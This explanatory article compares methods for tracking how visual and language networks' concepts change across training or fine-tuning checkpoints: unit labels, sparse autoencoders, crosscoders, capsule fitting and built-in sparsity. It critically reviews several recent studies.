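Most studies follow single units. When unit 15 switches from detecting dogs to detecting waterfalls, tracking that unit alone can't show whether the network has stopped detecting dogs or now detects them with other units. To find out, researchers can follow *directions*, which are fixed weighted sums of units' activations, such as three times one unit's activation plus four times another's. This takes more work because they have to find the directions and then recognise them again at the next checkpoint.

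### The case for units

Anyone with a saved network can score its units directly, so the result can't depend on how well a second model was trained. A unit also keeps the same index from one checkpoint to the next.

In AlexNet, single units are unusually good directions for detecting concepts, since randomly rotating conv5 removed 80% of its unique detectors. But in a related test by Zhou and colleagues, new upper layers trained on rotated activations were almost as accurate as those trained on the originals (51.7% against 51.9%).

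The rotation compares units only with random directions, so a carefully chosen combination of units could match a concept better than any single unit does. Single units may also have less of an advantage over random directions in networks with batch normalization, such as ResNets.

### What a unit's history can miss

Several units can share a concept, and one unit can respond to several concepts, as the GoogLeNet unit for horses and dogs does. Many researchers think this mixing is unavoidable because networks represent more concepts than they have units, an arrangement they call superposition.

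An invented layer with three units shows how this can mislead. The numbers are average activations.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, before fine-tuning | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Dogs, after fine-tuning | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Waterfalls, before and after | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Unit 1 responds most to dogs before fine-tuning and most to waterfalls afterwards, so its label would change. But its response to waterfalls does not change, and the network still detects dogs with unit 2. The mixture 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 shows this better than unit 1 alone. Its response to dogs is 5 before fine-tuning and 4 afterwards, and its response to waterfalls is 1.2 both times.

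### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Here the right mixture was known in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds such mixtures without being told which concepts to look for. It is a small network trained to reproduce a layer's activations $x$ in two steps:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\,f$$

The encoder $W_E$ turns the activations into a much longer list of features $f$, and the decoder $W_D$ rebuilds the activations from them. (Both steps also add constants, left out here.) Training minimises

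$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few. Each feature's direction is its decoder vector, which has one number per unit. In the invented layer before fine-tuning, a dog feature would have the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0).

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder of this kind, PatchSAE, on CLIP's image network. It turns the 768 activations for each image patch into 49,152 features, including ones for yellow flowers and the printed word "milk".

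The features capture most, but not all, of the information CLIP uses to classify images. When Lim and colleagues replaced CLIP's original activations with reconstructions from the features, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. Switching off the features most active for each class lowered accuracy much further, but switching off the same number of random features made little difference.

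If an autoencoder has no feature for a concept, the network may not represent the concept, or the autoencoder may have failed to find it (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025, *TopK Language Models*).

### Recognising a direction at the next checkpoint

Feature 500 of one autoencoder has no particular relation to feature 500 of another. Takahashi and colleagues note that even two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. If a researcher trains a new autoencoder at each checkpoint, a feature can therefore disappear from one checkpoint to the next even if the network hasn't changed.

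Järve and colleagues matched features across autoencoders by finding those that respond to the same images. The matches depend on a similarity cut-off and can fail when one autoencoder uses several features for a concept that another represents with one.

Another solution is to train one autoencoder at a single checkpoint and use it for all the others. Each feature then keeps the same number across checkpoints, but the features cover only concepts the network had at the checkpoint used for training. A concept that forms later has no feature of its own, so it shows up as a mixture of old features or is lost in the reconstruction error.

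### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several networks or checkpoints at once. All of them share one list of features, but each has its own decoder. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the usual form for an original network and its fine-tuned version:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^{\text{old}} x^{\text{old}} + W_E^{\text{new}} x^{\text{new}}), \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{old}} = W_D^{\text{old}} f, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{new}} = W_D^{\text{new}} f$$

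Here $x^{\text{old}}$ and $x^{\text{new}}$ are the two networks' activations for the same input. Each feature $i$ has two decoder vectors, $d_i^{\text{old}}$ and $d_i^{\text{new}}$, and their lengths show which network uses it:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{new}} \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means only the original network has the feature, a value near 0.5 means both do, and a value near 0 means only the fine-tuned network does.

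The directions of the two vectors also show whether a concept has moved between units. In the invented layer, the dog feature would have the vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Both have length 1, so $R$ is 0.5 and the feature is shared. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, so the concept has moved somewhat. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses this idea to follow features through a series of tasks.

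Crosscoders can also follow a network through its original training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies them to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from language models. One comparison used checkpoints trained on 1 billion and 286 billion words or word pieces. Between them, low-level or uninterpretable features faded, while detectors for grammatical categories emerged and grew stronger. This resembles the order that Khan and colleagues reported for image networks, but the plot shows only ten features. Checkpoints far apart in training were harder to compare because more of the crosscoder's features never became active.

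Vision researchers have built dictionaries shared across different networks. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes an early one called USAE. For each batch of images, one randomly chosen network supplies the features, and USAE must reconstruct every network's activations from them. The same method could be applied to AlexNet's checkpoints by treating each one as a separate network.

ImageNet should provide enough data for this. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations to compare two language models. ImageNet's training images would provide about 200 million pairs, because each conv5 map has 169 positions, though neighbouring positions are far from independent.

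A crosscoder may be less reliable when the networks it compares differ a lot. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with one that uses only some of its parts for each input, and finds that the standard method of training crosscoders overestimates how much such models share. The same error could occur with an ImageNet network fine-tuned on retinal images, making it look as if object concepts had survived when they hadn't.

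### Does adapting CLIP create new concepts?

Lim and colleagues used an autoencoder, PatchSAE, to test whether CLIP learns new concepts when it adapts to a new task or only connects existing concepts to new classes. The adaptation method, MaPLe, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a few extra inputs, called prompt tokens, for both the image and the text network. They could therefore use the same autoencoder before and after adaptation.

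Lim and colleagues tested 11 datasets. MaPLe learned from a few images per class in half of the classes. For each of these classes, they then counted the features that were highly active before adaptation, after it, or both. Four of the datasets show the range of results.

| Dataset | Features active before and after | Only before | Only after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
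| Flowers102 (flowers) | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

On flowers, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points with almost no change in the active features. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. The main exception is EuroSAT, where about 37% of the features that were highly active for a class after adaptation (4.1 of 11.0) hadn't been highly active before. This fits the pattern from medical images and blood cells, where unfamiliar images changed the labels more.

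The new connections didn't always help with other classes. On the EuroSAT classes that MaPLe hadn't trained on, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 55.8%.

But the design makes new concepts hard to find, because CLIP's weights couldn't change and the autoencoder had learned its features from unadapted CLIP. Even the 4.1 additional features for EuroSAT are therefore old features that became active for different images. The result does show that a network can get much better at a new task without changing what it detects. It doesn't conflict with the label changes in AlexNet, because Lim and colleagues didn't test full fine-tuning, which could change the features themselves.

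### Are forgotten concepts really gone?

A network trained on one task after another often gets worse at the earlier ones. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the network also loses the concepts it learned for those tasks. Unlike Lim and colleagues, they let the weights change.

The experiments used ResNet-18s trained on small images from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, divided into two or ten tasks with different classes. The training methods were plain fine-tuning and three that try to prevent forgetting: EWC protects weights that mattered for earlier tasks, LwF trains the network to preserve its old outputs, and DER++ also replays old images.

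After each task, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations for that task's images. After the network had learned later tasks, they applied the same autoencoder, unchanged, to its new activations for those images. A feature counted as active if it exceeded its own average activation on at least 5% of the images.

If a feature was no longer active, the concept might have moved to other units. To check, Filus and colleagues fitted a linear translation from the new activations $h_{\text{new}}$ to the old ones:

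$$T(h_{\text{new}}) = W h_{\text{new}} + b \approx h_{\text{old}}$$

In the invented layer, such a translation could turn the new response to dogs, (0, 5, 0), back into the old one, (3, 4, 0). The old dog feature would then be fully active again. This leads to five possible outcomes for a feature, the last three of which apply only to features that seem deleted:

- *Retained*: it is still active in the network's new activations.
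- *Seemingly deleted*: it is no longer active in them.
- *Recovered*: it becomes active again after the translation.
- *Decodable*: it stays inactive, but a linear classifier can still predict from the new activations which images used to activate it.
- *Lost*: neither the translation nor the classifier finds it.

Plain fine-tuning and EWC appeared to delete the most features. The translation recovered many of them, and with LwF on the two-task version of Tiny ImageNet, almost none remained deleted. One recovered feature had responded to bison. A more flexible, nonlinear translation was no better overall and recovered one to three more features in only two cases.

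Recovery became harder as more tasks followed, especially with plain fine-tuning and DER++. After translation, accuracy on the old task fully returned only with LwF. So some information became harder to reach, though Filus and colleagues found no feature that was completely lost.

That last result means little, because their criterion for "lost" is almost impossible to meet. It requires the classifier to have an F1 score of exactly 0. With precision $P$ (the share of its positive predictions that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of positive images it finds), the score is

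$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a feature used to be active on 5% of the images. A classifier that picks half of all images at random would have a precision of 0.05 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.09. By this criterion, that score would count as evidence that the concept had survived. Filus and colleagues acknowledge that a very low F1 may mean only marginal recoverability. Balanced accuracy is more informative, since random guessing gives 0.5. For a bird feature that stayed inactive after plain fine-tuning, balanced accuracy was 0.88.

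Good recovery doesn't prove that the network retained the concept either. The translation and the classifier both learn from images from the old task, so they might detect bison even in a network that had never trained on bison. A control should apply the same procedure to a network trained only on the new task. If the procedure recovered nearly as many features there, most of the apparent retention would come from general visual features and the additional fitting.

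Still, the experiment shows that a fixed direction can mislead in the same way a unit's label can. The old autoencoder's features seemed to disappear until the translation corrected for changes across the layer.

### Following the region a concept occupies

Researchers can also start with a known concept, rather than search for directions, and see where the network's activations for images of that concept lie. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) encloses the activations of all images of a concept in a simple shape, a capsule. Wilam's concept profiles similarly follow concepts across all neurons.

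They scale each image's activations $x_i$ to length 1 and average them. The direction of this average is the capsule's axis $a$. The span is the distance from the axis to the most distant image:

$$s_a = \max_i\,(1 - \cos(x_i, a))$$

A small span means all the images point in nearly the same direction. Two other numbers give the smallest and largest lengths of the original activations. Between checkpoints, the axis can rotate and the span can widen or narrow.

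Tang and colleagues defined 1,000 visual concepts from images with labelled boxes around objects and regions, and fitted each capsule to 50 images. They followed these concepts while training a CLIP network from random weights. In the last block of layers they examined, the average span fell from about 0.61 to 0.28, which means the angle between the axis and the most distant image shrank from about 67° to 44°. The spans widened in earlier blocks. The axes rotated in every block they examined.

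They also followed two models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Qwen2-VL, a model for images and text, learned to answer questions about pictures. Almost all the change in its visual concepts was in the last layer, where the axes moved by a cosine distance of about 0.026, or 13°. Qwen2.5, a language model, was trained on mathematics problems. In its last layer, only 7 of 18 concepts changed their span by more than 0.005. The largest change was in "minute", whose span fell from 0.711 to 0.594.

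These results are weaker evidence about individual visual concepts than they seem, because the capsules barely separate one concept from another. In a fully trained CLIP network, a capsule contained 94% of new images of its concept on average. The published scores imply that it also contained about 77% of images without the concept, and that this figure was about 92% in the language part of Qwen2-VL. If the activations for all images moved together, the capsule for dogs would move too, even if nothing specific to dogs had changed. The concepts did move by similar amounts during CLIP training. Subtracting the average activation over all images before fitting the capsules would help separate this shared movement from changes specific to one concept.

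Sampling adds noise. Capsules fitted to two separate sets of 50 images of the same concept had axes 0.014 apart on average, so the 0.026 in Qwen2-VL isn't far above it. Using the same images at every checkpoint would cancel part of this noise. The span also depends only on the most distant example. The axis for "minute" hardly moved, so its smaller span could come from a few of the 50 examples.

The CLIP comparison also starts only at epoch 10, because the axes have no useful meaning in an untrained network, so it misses the early period when other studies found the fastest changes. Tang and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for further study.

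### Building sparsity into the network

Takahashi and colleagues avoid a separate autoencoder by making the network itself sparse. In most layers of their language models, only the 64 largest of 1,024 or 2,048 activations stay active for each word or word piece:

$$y_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) & \text{if } x_i \text{ is among the 64 largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last two layers remain ordinary, and the restriction is phased in over the first 20% of training. Each position in the activation list then works like an autoencoder feature, but it keeps the same index at every checkpoint, as a unit does.

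The researchers' main example is position 894, which responds to the word "work". For the first 1,000 of 20,000 training steps, it responded selectively only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers. When the researchers artificially raised its activation, the model wrote more about work, so the position affects the output. They traced only this position in detail, and they chose it because it ended up specialised, so this example doesn't show how many other positions changed concept during training.

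Sparsity also reduced accuracy more than Takahashi and colleagues suggest. They describe the sparse models as largely on par with ordinary ones, but their largest model did much worse on some tests.

| Test | Ordinary model | Sparse model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 64.1% | 32.6% | About 25% |
| HellaSwag | 37.5% | 27.9% | 25% |
| WinoGrande | 53.2% | 52.3% | 50% |

On WinoGrande the scores are close, but both are near guessing, so they say little about the cost of sparsity.

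An image network could use the same restriction by keeping only the strongest few units at each position of conv5. Fewer units might then respond to unrelated concepts. Fine-tuning could still move a concept to another unit, however, so a unit's history could still be misleading. A network trained this way might also develop differently from an ordinary one, in which case we could learn little from its history about how AlexNet's units formed.

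### Has the dog concept been lost, moved or reused?

After unit 15's change from dogs to waterfalls, the network may no longer detect dogs (lost), or it may detect them with other units (moved). In either case, it may still use the unit's response to white, but for a new purpose (reused). The table shows what each method should find, assuming it captures the relevant concepts.

| Method | Dog concept lost | Dog concept moved | Response to white reused |
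|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of single units | Unit 15 changes from dog to waterfall | The same, though another unit may gain the label "dog" | The same, possibly with "white" in between |
| Fixed autoencoder with translation | Dog feature stays inactive | Dog feature becomes active again | White feature stays active and now helps to detect waterfalls |
| Crosscoder | Dog feature exists only in the original network | Dog feature is shared, but its two directions differ | White feature is shared and involves unit 15 in both networks |
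| Capsules | Dog images no longer lie close together | Dog axis rotates while the span stays small | Axis for white things hardly moves |
| Built-in sparsity | Same as for single units | Same as for single units | Same as for single units, with less mixing of concepts |

Reuse is the most plausible explanation for unit 15, given its intermediate label "white". The published results don't show whether the network as a whole became worse at detecting dogs, because they don't include a count of the remaining dog units.

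Following units first and directions second would keep most of the advantages of both. Researchers can use network dissection to find the units whose labels change, with little computation. They could then use an autoencoder trained on conv5 before fine-tuning to test whether the dog feature survived, adding the translation and the control that Filus and colleagues' experiment lacks. To test for reuse, they could remove the white feature from unit 15's activations after fine-tuning. If the unit then responded much less to waterfalls, it would still be relying on the feature that once helped it detect white dogs.
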